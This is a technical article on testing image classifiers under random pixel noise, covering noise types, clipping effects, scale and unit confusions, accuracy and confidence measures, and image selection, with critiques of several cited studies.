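# Testing image classifiers with random pixel noise: accuracy and true-class probability as the noise grows

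## What the test does and what it records

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in a picture and gives a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as cat, fox or dog. To test one with random pixel noise, a tester takes pictures whose correct class is known, changes their pixel colours at random, more strongly at each step, and records how often the classifier is right and how much probability it gives the correct class. Cameras produce noise of roughly this kind, which *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) traces to the sensor's electronics, gain (the amplification of the signal) and temperature. A score on clean pictures therefore leaves out conditions that a classifier will meet in ordinary use.

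Suppose the picture is a photograph of a cat and the classifier has only three classes. The table shows the classifier's outputs as noise is added. These outputs are invented for illustration, but the two noise levels are the ones that *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) labels mild and strong. σ is the standard deviation of the random change, and a logit is the raw score that the network gives a class before the scores are converted to probabilities.

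| Version of the photograph | σ | Logits (cat, fox, dog) | Probabilities (cat, fox, dog) | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 6.0, 2.5, 2.0 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | cat |
| Mildly noisy | 0.1 | 4.0, 3.0, 2.0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | cat |
| Heavily noisy | 0.5 | 1.5, 3.5, 1.0 | 0.11, 0.82, 0.07 | fox |

Under mild noise, the classifier still answers correctly, so accuracy doesn't change, but the probability it gives "cat" drops by 0.28. Under heavy noise, it answers incorrectly and gives the wrong class a probability of 0.82.

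### From pixels to probabilities

A colour image file stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Each number, called a pixel intensity, is a whole number from 0 to 255 that gives the brightness of one colour at that pixel. Testers usually divide intensities by 255 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1, and the σ values in the table refer to that scale. A grey image needs only one intensity per pixel, so a 28 × 28 image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 intensities. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528.

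The test adds random noise to each pixel's red, green and blue intensities, which run from 0 to 1. An orange-brown pixel with stored values 200, 120 and 40 has intensities of about 0.78, 0.47 and 0.16. At σ = 0.1, the random changes might be +0.05, −0.12 and +0.03, which turn the pixel a slightly redder orange. At σ = 0.5, they might be +0.40, −0.65 and +0.10. Red would then be 1.18 and green −0.18, both out of range, so the test sets them to 1 and 0 (clipping) and the pixel turns crimson. *ConwayNet* (2026), which tests a new network design, adds independent noise to every channel of every pixel, clips the results, and then rounds them down to one of the 256 values that a file can hold.

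The network passes the noisy intensities through its layers and ends with one logit per class. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by their sum makes the results add up to 1. For the clean photograph, the three exponentials are 403.4, 12.2 and 7.4, which sum to 423.0. Dividing 403.4 by 423.0 gives the 0.95 in the table.

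The formula's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, while each extra point of difference between two classes multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.72. The probabilities also add up to 1 for any image. Even if noise has reduced a photograph to static, the formula divides the full probability among cat, fox and dog, though not necessarily evenly.

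### The noise sweep and its three measures

A noise sweep tests the same images at a series of rising noise levels, so that the results form a curve. The spacing of the levels varies widely between tests. The sweep in *ConwayNet* has nine levels of Gaussian noise, from σ = 0.08 to σ = 1.20. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, raised σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Swingler (2022), in *A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms*, replaced pixels instead of shifting their intensities. At each of 30 levels, Swingler gave random new colours to a number of pixels equal to 2% of the image. Swingler tested 590 photographs at every level and recorded accuracy, the average probability of the correct label, and the label's average rank in the model's ordered output.

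For a batch of n images, write y_i for the label of image i and p_i(k) for the probability that the model gives class k on the noisy version. A full record then has three entries at each level:

- Accuracy is the share of images for which the class with the highest output is the labelled class.
- Mean true-class probability is the average of p_i(y_i), the probability of the labelled class, whether or not that class ranks first.
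- Mean top-class confidence is the average of max_k p_i(k), the probability of whichever class ranks first.

On a right answer, true-class probability and top-class confidence are the same number: 0.67 for the mildly noisy cat. On a wrong answer they come apart. The heavily noisy cat has a true-class probability of 0.11 and a top-class confidence of 0.82. The gap between the two averages therefore comes entirely from the errors:

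$$\text{mean top-class confidence} - \text{mean true-class probability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\left(\max_k p_i(k) - p_i(y_i)\right)$$

A batch might contain the heavily noisy cat and three images that the model classifies correctly with probabilities of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60. The model's accuracy on this batch would be 0.75, its mean top-class confidence 0.76 and its mean true-class probability 0.58. The literature uses "confidence" for both of these means, so a tester could report either one under that name.

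In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) distinguished the probability a classifier gives its top class from the probability it gives the true class. They argued that top-class probability tends to be high even on errors because it is the largest of the probabilities. They also gave two limits for true-class probability. The classifier's answer must be right if this probability is above 1/2, since no other class can have more, and wrong if it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, since some other class must have more. Between these limits the answer can be right or wrong. ImageNet, a large photograph collection used in many of these tests, has 1,000 classes, so this range runs from 0.001 to 0.5. Accuracy therefore cannot be calculated from mean true-class probability, and a tester has to record both. Measuring true-class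 probability also requires the label, which a tester has but a system in daily use does not, so Corbière and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the probability.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kanamugire and Djoumessi, 2026) tests four networks that classify blood cells as malaria-infected or uninfected over a range of noise levels. It defines confidence as the softmax probability of the true class, but one of its results is impossible under that definition. At σ = 0.50, its table lists an accuracy of 0.570 and a confidence of 0.826 for one of the networks, a vision transformer. With two classes, the true class has a probability of at most 0.5 when the network is wrong, so the average cannot exceed 0.570 × 1 + 0.430 × 0.5 = 0.785. An average of 0.826 would be possible if confidence meant the probability of the top class. The cause may be a different calculation in the code or a misprint,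 but this can't be determined from the paper.

The slip matters because the study's abstract reports that confidence degrades faster than accuracy and recommends using the drop in confidence as a signal for human review. At σ = 0.10, the printed confidence is lower than accuracy for three of the four networks and equal to it for the fourth. But at σ = 0.50, accuracy is lower than confidence for all four. How far a clinic could rely on the confidence figure depends on which quantity it is.

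For vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words, "confidence" can mean two more things. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, recorded the percentage a model writes when prompted for its confidence and, separately, the average probability of the tokens (word pieces) in its answer. Token probability is closely related to top-class confidence, but the written percentage is generated text and can be unrelated to the model's probabilities.

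Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the predictions with a top-class confidence near 0.8 are correct.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of their time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that overconfidence can become more visible on corrupted images. A noise sweep allows a rough check for overconfidence without extra model runs. If mean top-class confidence is higher than accuracy at a given noise level, the model is overconfident on average at that level. Mean true-class probability is unsuitable for this check because it can differ from accuracy even when a model is perfectly calibrated. For example, a two-class model that always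 gives its top class 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its mean true-class probability is only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

### Random changes and adversarial changes

Each draw (one random noisy version of one image) comes from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the model, so the sweep shows what a typical change of each strength does. An adversarial change is found by searching for a small alteration that makes a particular model fail on a particular image. The search often follows the model's gradients, which show whether to raise or lower each pixel intensity to reduce the score of the correct class.

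Random noise and a worst-case perturbation can cause the same error, but the random noise has to be larger. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows a picture of a cauliflower that a network labels "artichoke" after either change. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) cites a theoretical result for linear classifiers, which decide by a weighted sum of the inputs. The ratio of the random change needed to fool them to the worst-case change needed grows as √d, where d is the number of inputs. For 150,528 intensities, √d is about 388.

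A classifier can therefore score well under random noise and still make an error very close to the clean image. In an example from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), the error rate on copies of one image with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.05 was about 1.7%, which a noise test would report as 98% accuracy. A gradient-based search starting from the same clean image still found an error. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) state explicitly that their benchmark measures performance under common corruptions, not worst-case changes.

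### What testers use the results for

One use of the test is to compare models that perform similarly on clean images. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026) tested networks that decide whether a driver's eyes are open or closed, and scored them by Macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the result over the classes. DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer, declined gradually from 0.969 under mild Gaussian noise to 0.809 under severe noise. MobileNetV3-Large and ShuffleNetV2 fell to 0.461 under mild noise, labelling every open eye as closed. Plain accuracy could have hidden this failure. If a model labels every eye as closed, a Macro-F1 of 0.461 implies that about 86% of the test images show closed eyes, so its accuracy would also be about 86%. The ranking of the networks changed under blur and altered brightness, so a ranking measured with noise may not apply to other kinds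 of image degradation.

A sweep also shows the noise level at which a model fails, once the tester has defined failure. Swingler defined it as accuracy falling to 50%. ResNet50 reached that point with 8% of pixels replaced, EfficientNetB0 with 16% and InceptionV3 with 24%. All 590 photographs were chosen because ResNet50 classified them correctly without noise, which if anything favoured ResNet50. Levene and Harris instead looked for the knee of the curve, where error changes from rising slowly to rising steeply. For their MNIST network, with noise on every pixel, the knee was at σ = 0.19, where the error was already 2.8 times its clean value. They measured error as the squared distance between the probabilities and the correct answer. They also scaled the noise to each pixel's own spread, so their σ is not the same measure as the σ in the cat example.

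The noise level at which accuracy falls depends on both the model and the images. In *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, noise with a variance of 0.05 (σ of about 0.22) reduced a digit classifier's accuracy to roughly 18%, while a classifier of small colour photographs from the CIFAR collection was still about 63% accurate.

The test can also check whether changes in a model's confidence reveal its failures. *KS(conf)* (2018) added noise to 100,000 images and compared the confidence scores with those on clean images. For the network NASNetAlarge, noise of σ = 10 on the 0 to 255 scale (about 0.04 on the 0 to 1 scale) was almost undetectable from the scores, but strong noise was reliably detectable for every network. The test needs to record accuracy as well as confidence, because confidence can stay steady while accuracy falls. Ferdous found that under severe darkening with some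 added noise, the accuracy of the model Qwen2-VL-2B on four-option questions fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly worse than guessing, while the confidence it stated in words fell by 0.03 and its token probability by 0.06. This result shows that a model can fail almost completely while both measures of confidence barely change, but it is weak evidence of how often pixel noise alone has this effect, because there were only about 100 images per condition and darkness caused much of the damage.

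## Choosing the noise and setting its scale

"Resampling the pixel colours" can mean redrawing each intensity from a normal distribution centred on its old value, giving some of the pixels entirely new colours, or moving the picture's existing colours to new positions. Each method has its own setting, and the numbers are not interchangeable. A setting of 0.08 is mild noise if it is a standard deviation and fairly strong noise if it is a variance (σ of about 0.28). If it is the fraction of pixels replaced, 92% of the picture stays unchanged.

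### Redrawing, replacing and exchanging colours

Write x for a pixel intensity and x̃ for its noisy value. Additive Gaussian noise is

$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{clip}(x + \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where clip stands for clipping to the range from 0 to 1. Adding ε to x is the same as redrawing x from a normal distribution with mean x. The setting is the variance σ² or its square root σ. Every intensity in the picture changes, and about two thirds of the draws lie within σ of zero.

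The main reason to choose Gaussian noise is that others have used it. Hendrycks and Dietterich included it in ImageNet-C, their benchmark of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities, and noted that it can appear in low light. The main drawback of Gaussian noise is that clipping changes it more than you would expect from the formula.

Replacement noise works on whole pixels. With probability q a pixel gets a new random colour, and otherwise it keeps its old one:

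$$(\tilde{R}, \tilde{G}, \tilde{B}) = \begin{cases}(U_1, U_2, U_3) & \text{with probability } q\\ (R, G, B) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad U_1, U_2, U_3 \sim \mathcal{U}[0,1]$$

The new colours are always valid, so they don't need clipping. The setting q also has a natural maximum of 1, at which nothing of the original picture is left.

*Strategies for Robust Image Classification* uses this formula to imitate stuck pixels, a camera fault. It also imitates hot pixels (all channels at 1) and dead pixels (all at 0). The paper changes only one to five pixels per picture, less than 1% of the pixels even in a 28 × 28 digit, whereas Swingler used steps of 2%. Dead pixels hardly affected the digit classifier, because most of a digit picture is already black and setting a black pixel to 0 does nothing. The fraction of pixels replaced can therefore be much larger than the fraction that visibly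 changes.

Before replacing pixels, the tester has to decide whether to fix their number or replace each pixel with probability q. With a probability, the number varies from draw to draw. In a digit of 784 pixels at q = 0.08, it is about 63, give or take 8, so on small pictures it is better to fix the number. If each level adds noise to the picture from the level before, the tester also has to decide whether a later level can pick pixels that already have new colours. If it can, twelve levels of 2% change about 21.5% of the picture rather than 24%, and thirty levels change about 45% rather than 60%.

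Exchanging pixels creates no new colours. If i numbers the pixel positions, then

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_{\pi(i)}$$

where π is a random rearrangement that moves a fraction r of the pixels and leaves the others in place. The picture keeps its average brightness and exactly the same stock of colours, so a drop in accuracy must come from their arrangement. This makes exchange a good control for the other two methods, which both alter the overall colours. But its strength depends heavily on the picture, since swapping two pixels of the same blue sky changes nothing. A classifier may also stay above chance on a fully shuffled picture if colour alone gives some classes away.

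Two further kinds of noise often appear beside these. Shot noise imitates the randomness of light arriving as separate photons:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{clip}(k/c), \qquad k \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(c\,x)$$

c is the average number of photons a fully bright pixel collects, so a smaller c means stronger noise. Before clipping, the variance is x/c, which is zero for a black pixel. *ConwayNet* lowers c from 60 to 0.4. At 0.4, about two thirds of white pixels receive no photons and turn black, but a black background stays clean and the object remains recognisable. Including shot noise can therefore be enough to keep an average score over several noise types well above chance at the strongest noise level.

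Impulse noise sets an intensity to 0 with probability c/2 and to 1 with probability c/2, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Hendrycks and Dietterich give bit errors as one cause. Impulse noise resembles replacement noise, but it sets each affected value to an extreme, so it changes an affected mid-grey pixel more on average.

The choice of noise can determine which of two models looks better. *ConwayNet* compares a digit classifier with and without an added rule that regulates each layer's output. On a public set of corrupted digits, both versions scored 85.0% under shot noise, but under impulse noise the classifier scored 83.5% with the rule and 41.7% without it. Gaussian noise is the better choice for comparing results with published figures, and replacement noise is the better choice for questions about random colours. Showing that one model is more robust to noise in general requires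 testing with more than one kind.

### What clipping does

Clipping is harmless when σ is small and the picture has few very dark or very bright areas. Otherwise it changes both the average intensity and the spread of the noise.

Take a black area, where x = 0. Half of the draws are negative, and clipping returns them to 0. The other half remain, so the average rises to

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{x}] \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40\,\sigma$$

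Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.38 and clipping pixel values to the range 0 to 1 brightens black areas to an average of about 0.15 and darkens white areas to about 0.85. The average gap between black and white shrinks from 1 to 0.70, so a test with strong Gaussian noise is partly a test of reduced contrast.

At mid-grey, x = 0.5, the two sides balance and the average stays put, but the spread shrinks. A draw goes out of range when it is more than 0.5 from zero. With σ = 0.5 that is one standard deviation, and about 32% of draws are further out. For mid-grey in general, let a = 0.5/σ, and let φ and Φ be the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The variance after clipping is

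$$s^2 = \sigma^2\left[2\Phi(a) - 1 - 2a\,\varphi(a)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - \Phi(a)\right]$$

The first term comes from draws that stay in range, and the second from draws that are clipped to 0 or 1. For σ = 0.5, the terms are 0.050 and 0.079, which sum to 0.129. The square root is 0.36, so the root-mean-square noise after clipping is a little over 70% of the nominal 0.5.

The table gives the results of this arithmetic for both the ImageNet-C levels and the four stronger levels that *ConwayNet* adds, because no published set of corrupted images covers the whole range from clean pictures to pure noise.

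| Level | σ | Mid-grey values clipped | Standard deviation delivered at mid-grey | Average of a black area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 0.08 | 0% | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 2 | 0.12 | under 0.01% | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 0.18 | 0.5% | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 4 | 0.26 | 5% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 0.38 | 19% | 0.32 | 0.15 |
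| *ConwayNet*, level 6 | 0.50 | 32% | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| *ConwayNet*, level 7 | 0.70 | 48% | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| *ConwayNet*, level 8 | 0.90 | 58% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| *ConwayNet*, level 9 | 1.20 | 68% | 0.44 | 0.34 |

When σ more than triples, from 0.38 to 1.20, the standard deviation of the noise after clipping rises only from 0.32 to 0.44. The picture still gets much worse, because the average gap between black and white falls from 0.70 to 0.31. This loss of contrast causes most of the added damage at the top of the range. If σ keeps growing, every channel ends up at 0 or 1 with nearly equal probability, whatever the original colour, so the picture contains only eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta.

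Clipping also makes the strength of the noise depend on how bright each part of the picture is. After clipping, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.38 has a standard deviation of about 0.22 in a black area and 0.32 in a mid-grey one. Two sets of photographs can therefore receive quite different amounts of noise at the same σ if one is mostly dark.

A tester can avoid the pile-up at 0 and 1 by redrawing any out-of-range value until it falls within range, but the same σ then produces different noise. At σ = 0.38, redrawing raises the average value of a black area to about 0.30, twice as much as clipping does, because clipping sets negative values to 0 while redrawing replaces them with positive ones. At mid-grey with σ = 0.5, the resulting standard deviation is 0.27 with redrawing and 0.36 with clipping. At very large σ, the redrawn values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they do under replacement noise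 with q = 1. Clipping is the better default because the ImageNet-C formula uses it and a real sensor also saturates at its limits.

*Strategies for Robust Image Classification* limits each noise draw to between −1 and 1, adds it to the image, and then clips the sum. The limit on the noise makes almost no difference at the levels used in that paper, since fewer than 0.2% of draws fall outside it even at σ = 0.32. At σ = 1, it would affect 32% of draws.

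### Comparing a standard deviation with a fraction of pixels

The root-mean-square (RMS) change puts the different settings on one scale. It is the square root of the average squared difference between old and new intensities. For unclipped Gaussian noise it is simply σ. For replacement noise on an intensity x it is

$$\sqrt{q\left[\tfrac{1}{12} + \left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right]}$$

Replacing a fraction p of pixels of intensity x with uniform random values between 0 and 1 changes the image by a root-mean-square amount of √(p(1/12 + (x − 1/2)²)). The 1/12 is the variance of the random values, and the other term is the squared distance of the old intensity from the middle of the range. Replacing 8% of the pixels in a mid-grey image gives √(0.08/12), or about 0.08, which equals the standard deviation of the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. In an all-black or all-white image, replacing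 8% gives about 0.16.

The RMS change grows with the square root of q, the fraction of pixels replaced, so doubling it takes four times as many pixels. Swingler's three networks fell to 50% accuracy when 8%, 16% and 24% of pixels were replaced, which correspond to RMS changes of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.14 at mid-grey. The most robust network therefore reached 50% accuracy at three times as many replaced pixels as the least robust one, but at only 1.7 times the RMS change. Both ratios are correct, but reporting only one can make the difference between models look large or small.

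For a photograph whose intensities have mean m and standard deviation s, the bracket in the formula becomes 1/12 + s² + (m − ½)². The photographs in Swingler's test had an average intensity of 151 out of 255, or 0.59. If we assume s is 0.25, replacing 8% of pixels gives an RMS change of about 0.11. Exchanging a fraction r of pixels at random gives an RMS change of roughly s√(2r), which is also about 0.11 for r = 0.09. ResNet50 fell to 50% accuracy at these two settings, so for that network the two methods had a similar effect at a similar RMS change.

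That agreement does not hold in general, because RMS change measures how far the intensities moved, not how much of the picture remains. In a photograph whose intensities are all close to mid-grey, replacing every pixel with a random value changes them by an RMS of 0.29 and destroys the picture completely. Gaussian noise of σ = 0.38 changes them more, by 0.32 after clipping, but each noisy pixel still depends partly on its original value, so averaging over neighbours recovers part of the picture.

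Which of two noises is larger can also depend on the measure. At mid-grey, Gaussian noise of σ = 0.08 and replacement of 8% of pixels have the same RMS change. But the average absolute change is 0.064 for the Gaussian noise and only 0.020 for the replacement, because RMS squares each change and so gives extra weight to a few large ones. A network that reacts mostly to isolated bright specks will be affected more by replacement, and one that relies on fine texture may be affected more by a small change at every pixel.

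In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) reported that a vision transformer's accuracy fell from 96.0% on clean pictures to 91.5% under Gaussian noise, and to 62.0% with salt-and-pepper noise, the black-and-white form of impulse noise, on 10% of pixels. They attributed the difference to the high contrast of the specks. But salt-and-pepper noise at 10% has an RMS change of 0.16 on mid-grey, so the comparison isolates the effect of the kind of noise only if the Gaussian σ was also close to 0.16. To compare kinds of noise, a tester should first match their RMS changes on the actual test pictures.

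### Variance, standard deviation and the scale of the file

The most common unit error is to confuse σ with σ². A variance of 0.01, for example, means a σ of 0.1. Software adds to the confusion because NumPy's normal generator takes a standard deviation, while MATLAB's imnoise function takes a variance. Converting intensities from a 0 to 1 scale to the 0 to 255 scale of stored files changes σ from 0.1 to 25.5 and the variance from 0.01 to about 650, because the variance grows with the square of the scale.

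*Strategies for Robust Image Classification* doesn't make clear whether its noise levels are variances or standard deviations. It uses both terms for the noise setting in the same sentence, and later writes the distribution as N(0, σ²) while calling σ the variance. The levels run from 0.001 to 0.10, and the paper describes 0.05 as realistic. If the levels are variances, σ runs from about 0.03 to 0.32, and the 0.05 level is a σ of about 0.22, between severities 3 and 4 of ImageNet-C. If they are standard deviations, 0.05 is milder than severity 1.

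Variance is the natural reading of the paper's noise levels, but the evidence is mixed, so its scores are unsafe to use in any comparison that depends on the exact σ. The paper's remark that 0.10 gives an unusually large amount of noise suggests variance. Its score of about 63% on CIFAR photographs at the 0.05 level suggests standard deviation. If 0.05 is a variance, σ is about 0.22, and 63% would be surprisingly good, because an ordinary network in *ConwayNet* with better clean accuracy averaged only 68.8% on the same kind of photograph with σ between 0.04 and 0.10. The digit score of about 18% suggests variance, because an ordinary digit network in *ConwayNet* averaged 76% under noise that was always stronger than σ = 0.05.

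A σ above 1 is worth checking separately. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues, 2026) tests the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 with σ from 0.1 to 3.0. It states that σ refers to the 0 to 1 scale and that σ = 1 "already produces clearly visible grain". That description does not fit the arithmetic well. At σ = 1, clipping sends 62% of mid-grey values to 0 or 1, and the difference between the average values of black and white pixels falls from 1 to 0.37, so the image would look like heavy static with a faint picture behind it. At σ = 3, clipping affects 87% of mid-grey values and the difference is 0.13.

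The paper's σ values fit noise added after normalisation, the step that rescales intensities before they enter the network, better than noise added on the 0 to 255 scale. The image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 divides intensities by roughly 0.27, so σ = 1 after normalisation would equal 0.27 on the 0 to 1 scale. That is close to severity 4 of ImageNet-C, and "clearly visible grain" would be an accurate description. On the 0 to 255 scale, σ = 1 would be a single step, which nobody could see, and σ = 3 could hardly have halved the model's scores, as it did in some settings. This explanation is a guess, and it conflicts with the paper's formula, which clips to the range 0 to 255. The scores can still be used to compare methods at each noise level of that test, but it would be unwise to plot them against σ values from other work.

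Severity numbers can be misread as easily as σ, because the same number stands for different amounts of noise in different benchmarks. *ConwayNet* notes that CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of ImageNet-C, uses Gaussian noise from σ = 0.04 to 0.10. Its severity 5 is therefore weaker than severity 2 of ImageNet-C. Accuracy at severity 5 means little without the name of the benchmark, and giving σ is better still.

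### Where the noise enters

Most networks accept pictures of one fixed size, so the test has to resize them, which changes any noise already added. Suppose the program shrinks a photograph from 896 pixels wide to 224 by averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. Independent noise then falls to a quarter of its strength, so at σ = 0.38 the delivered noise at mid-grey drops from 0.32 to 0.08. But averaging does not remove the brightening of black areas to 0.15, so the network receives a fairly clean picture with hazy shadows.

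Enlarging a picture, by contrast, makes any noise already in it coarser. The transformer that Athreya and Rosen tested takes pictures 224 pixels wide, while CIFAR pictures are 32 pixels wide. Noise added at the original size would reach the network as blotches about seven pixels across, while noise added after enlargement would reach it as fine grain. Swingler resized first, so that each operation altered single pixels of the picture the network received. This order is right for testing the network itself, but in a test of a whole camera system, the noise should be added at the camera's resolution, before any resizing.

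Noise should be added before normalisation. *ConwayNet* normalises its digits by subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.5, which doubles every difference, so noise of σ = 0.38 added beforehand reaches the network as 0.76. The same noise added after normalisation is equivalent to only 0.19 on the original scale. Clipping to the range 0 to 1 after normalisation would be a worse mistake, because the normalised intensities run from −1 to 1 and everything darker than mid-grey would become mid-grey.

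The three colour channels can receive independent noise or share one draw per pixel. Independent draws give coloured speckle, while a shared draw gives grey grain that lightens or darkens pixels without adding a random tint, at least until clipping. Independent noise is also weaker for a network that relies on brightness. If brightness is the average of the three channels, the independent draws partly cancel and leave noise of σ/√3. At σ = 0.26 that is 0.15, compared with the full 0.26 for a shared draw. The same cancellation occurs if a program adds independent noise to three identical copies of a grey picture and then averages them. *ConwayNet* avoids it by keeping only one of the copies.

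The percentage of impulse noise can refer to whole pixels or to individual colour channels. Rossigneux and colleagues define it for whole pixels, so 10% noise turns 10% of the pixels black or white. The formula in *ConwayNet* treats each channel separately, so 10% noise alters at least one channel in about 27% of pixels (1 − 0.9³), and many of the specks are coloured.

The file format can also alter the images. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEGs, so its images with Gaussian noise also have slight compression damage. A tester who generates the noise from the formula will not reproduce those files exactly.

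Measuring how much the noise changes the finished images catches most errors in setting its scale. *ConwayNet* compares its noisy digits with a published set by the average absolute change per pixel. For shot noise, the change is 0.0425 in the published set and 0.0426 at *ConwayNet*'s fifth and strongest standard level. For impulse noise, it is 0.0849 in the published set and 0.0851 at *ConwayNet*'s fourth level. The check takes a few lines of code and would reveal a variance passed to the program as a standard deviation.

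## Running the test: images, random draws and sampling error

Once the tester has settled the kind of noise and its scale, the test itself is a short program:

1. Load the trained model and put it in evaluation mode. This turns off dropout, which disables random units during training, and makes batch normalisation use its stored averages. In training mode, batch normalisation rescales each picture using the others in its batch, so a picture's score would depend on its neighbours. Check the clean accuracy against the published figure, because mistakes in resizing or normalisation usually show up there.
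2. Choose n labelled images that the model did not see in training, and save the list.
3. Choose the noise levels, starting from zero. A trial run on 100 or 200 images shows where accuracy falls fastest, and most of the levels should go there.
4. For each image at each level, draw the noise from a random generator with a recorded seed, apply it and clip the result.
5. Run the model and save the probabilities of all the classes. For 50,000 images, 10 levels and 1,000 classes this takes about 2 GB, and the tester can then calculate new measures without running the model again.
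6. At each level, calculate accuracy, mean true-class probability and mean top-class confidence, each with its standard error.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with new seeds.
8. Save the seeds, the code, the software versions and some of the noisy pictures.

Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.additive_noise* (2019) shows why the code is worth saving. Its documentation defines the epsilon setting as the standard deviation of the noise. The Gaussian version sets the standard deviation to epsilon divided by √3, then multiplies the noise by epsilon again. On the 0 to 1 scale, an epsilon of 0.5 therefore gives a σ of about 0.14 before clipping, which a reader could not work out from the documentation.

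The same program also differs from a noise sweep in that it raises the noise on one image, with a fresh draw at each of up to 10,000 levels, and stops at the first wrong answer. A finer grid of levels therefore makes the same model look less robust. If the model fails on one draw in 1,000 over some range of mild noise, the program stops in that range about 1% of the time with 10 levels there, and about 63% of the time with 1,000. A sweep that averages over images at fixed levels doesn't have this problem.

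### Which images to use

Models usually do better on the images they trained on, with or without noise. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained models on seven image collections, using 100 random draws per image. It reports that a standard ResNet-18 scored 6.24 points higher on training images than on test images for CIFAR-10 photographs with uniform noise of up to ±0.03 on each intensity.

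That gap probably counts all the images, although the paper defines its score over only the images that the model classified correctly without noise. By that definition the test score is 97.64%, so a training score 6.24 points higher would exceed 100%. Over all images, the test score would be about 92.6% and the training score about 98.9%, which is possible. Either way, testing on training images would miss most of this model's errors.

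Testing a model only on images it classifies correctly without noise starts its accuracy curve at 100% and separates the effect of noise from errors the model makes anyway. Zhang and colleagues favor this choice, arguing that a model that keeps its wrong answer under noise is not meaningfully robust. However, it means that each model gets a different set of test images.

The paper's results show that scoring each network only on the images it classified correctly without noise can change which network looks better. One network, trained on worst-case changes by a method called adversarial logit pairing, was right on 73.98% of clean test images, compared with 94.85% for the standard network. Under noise of ±0.03, it scored 99.27% and the standard network scored 97.64%. Multiplying each score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images classified correctly both with and without noise,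 which was about 73% for the network trained on worst-case changes and 93% for the standard network. Under noise of ±0.12, the network trained on worst-case changes was better by this measure too, with about 69% against 45%.

A comparison is even harder to interpret if the tester keeps only the images that one model classifies correctly. Suppose models A and B each classify 80 of 100 clean images correctly, including 70 that both get right. If the tester keeps the 80 that A got right, A starts at 100% accuracy and B at 87.5%, although they are equally accurate on the full set. Swingler selected images this way, and took them from ImageNet's training set rather than from held-out data.

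When comparing models, the safest default is to use all the held-out images and show clean accuracy as the first point on the curve. The images that both models classify correctly can be a useful second set, but they will be easier than average, and adding a third model changes the set.

### Agreement with the label or with the clean prediction

Some tests don't use the label. They count how often the model's answer on a noisy image matches its own answer on the clean one. Here is an invented result for 100 images at one noise level:

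| Answer on the clean image | Answer on the noisy image | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 66 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 |
| Wrong | The same wrong class | 9 |
| Wrong | A different wrong class | 7 |

A report could use "robustness" for any of three numbers here. Accuracy under noise is 70%. Agreement with the clean prediction is 75%, because it counts the nine images that got the same wrong label both times and excludes the four that the model got right only with noise. Among the 80 images that the model got right without noise, both measures are 66/80, or 82.5%.

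Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, defined robustness as the probability that noise leaves the prediction unchanged. This measure needs no labels, so a tester can apply it to pictures from a system in daily use. But a classifier that assigns every picture to the same class gets a perfect score. Alfadly and colleagues point this out and compare only networks with similar accuracy on noise-free pictures.

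They also describe a stricter version, which gives an image a score of 1 if none of m draws changes the prediction and 0 otherwise. This score depends heavily on m. An image whose prediction changes on 1% of draws gets a score of 1 about 90% of the time with 10 draws and 37% of the time with 100.

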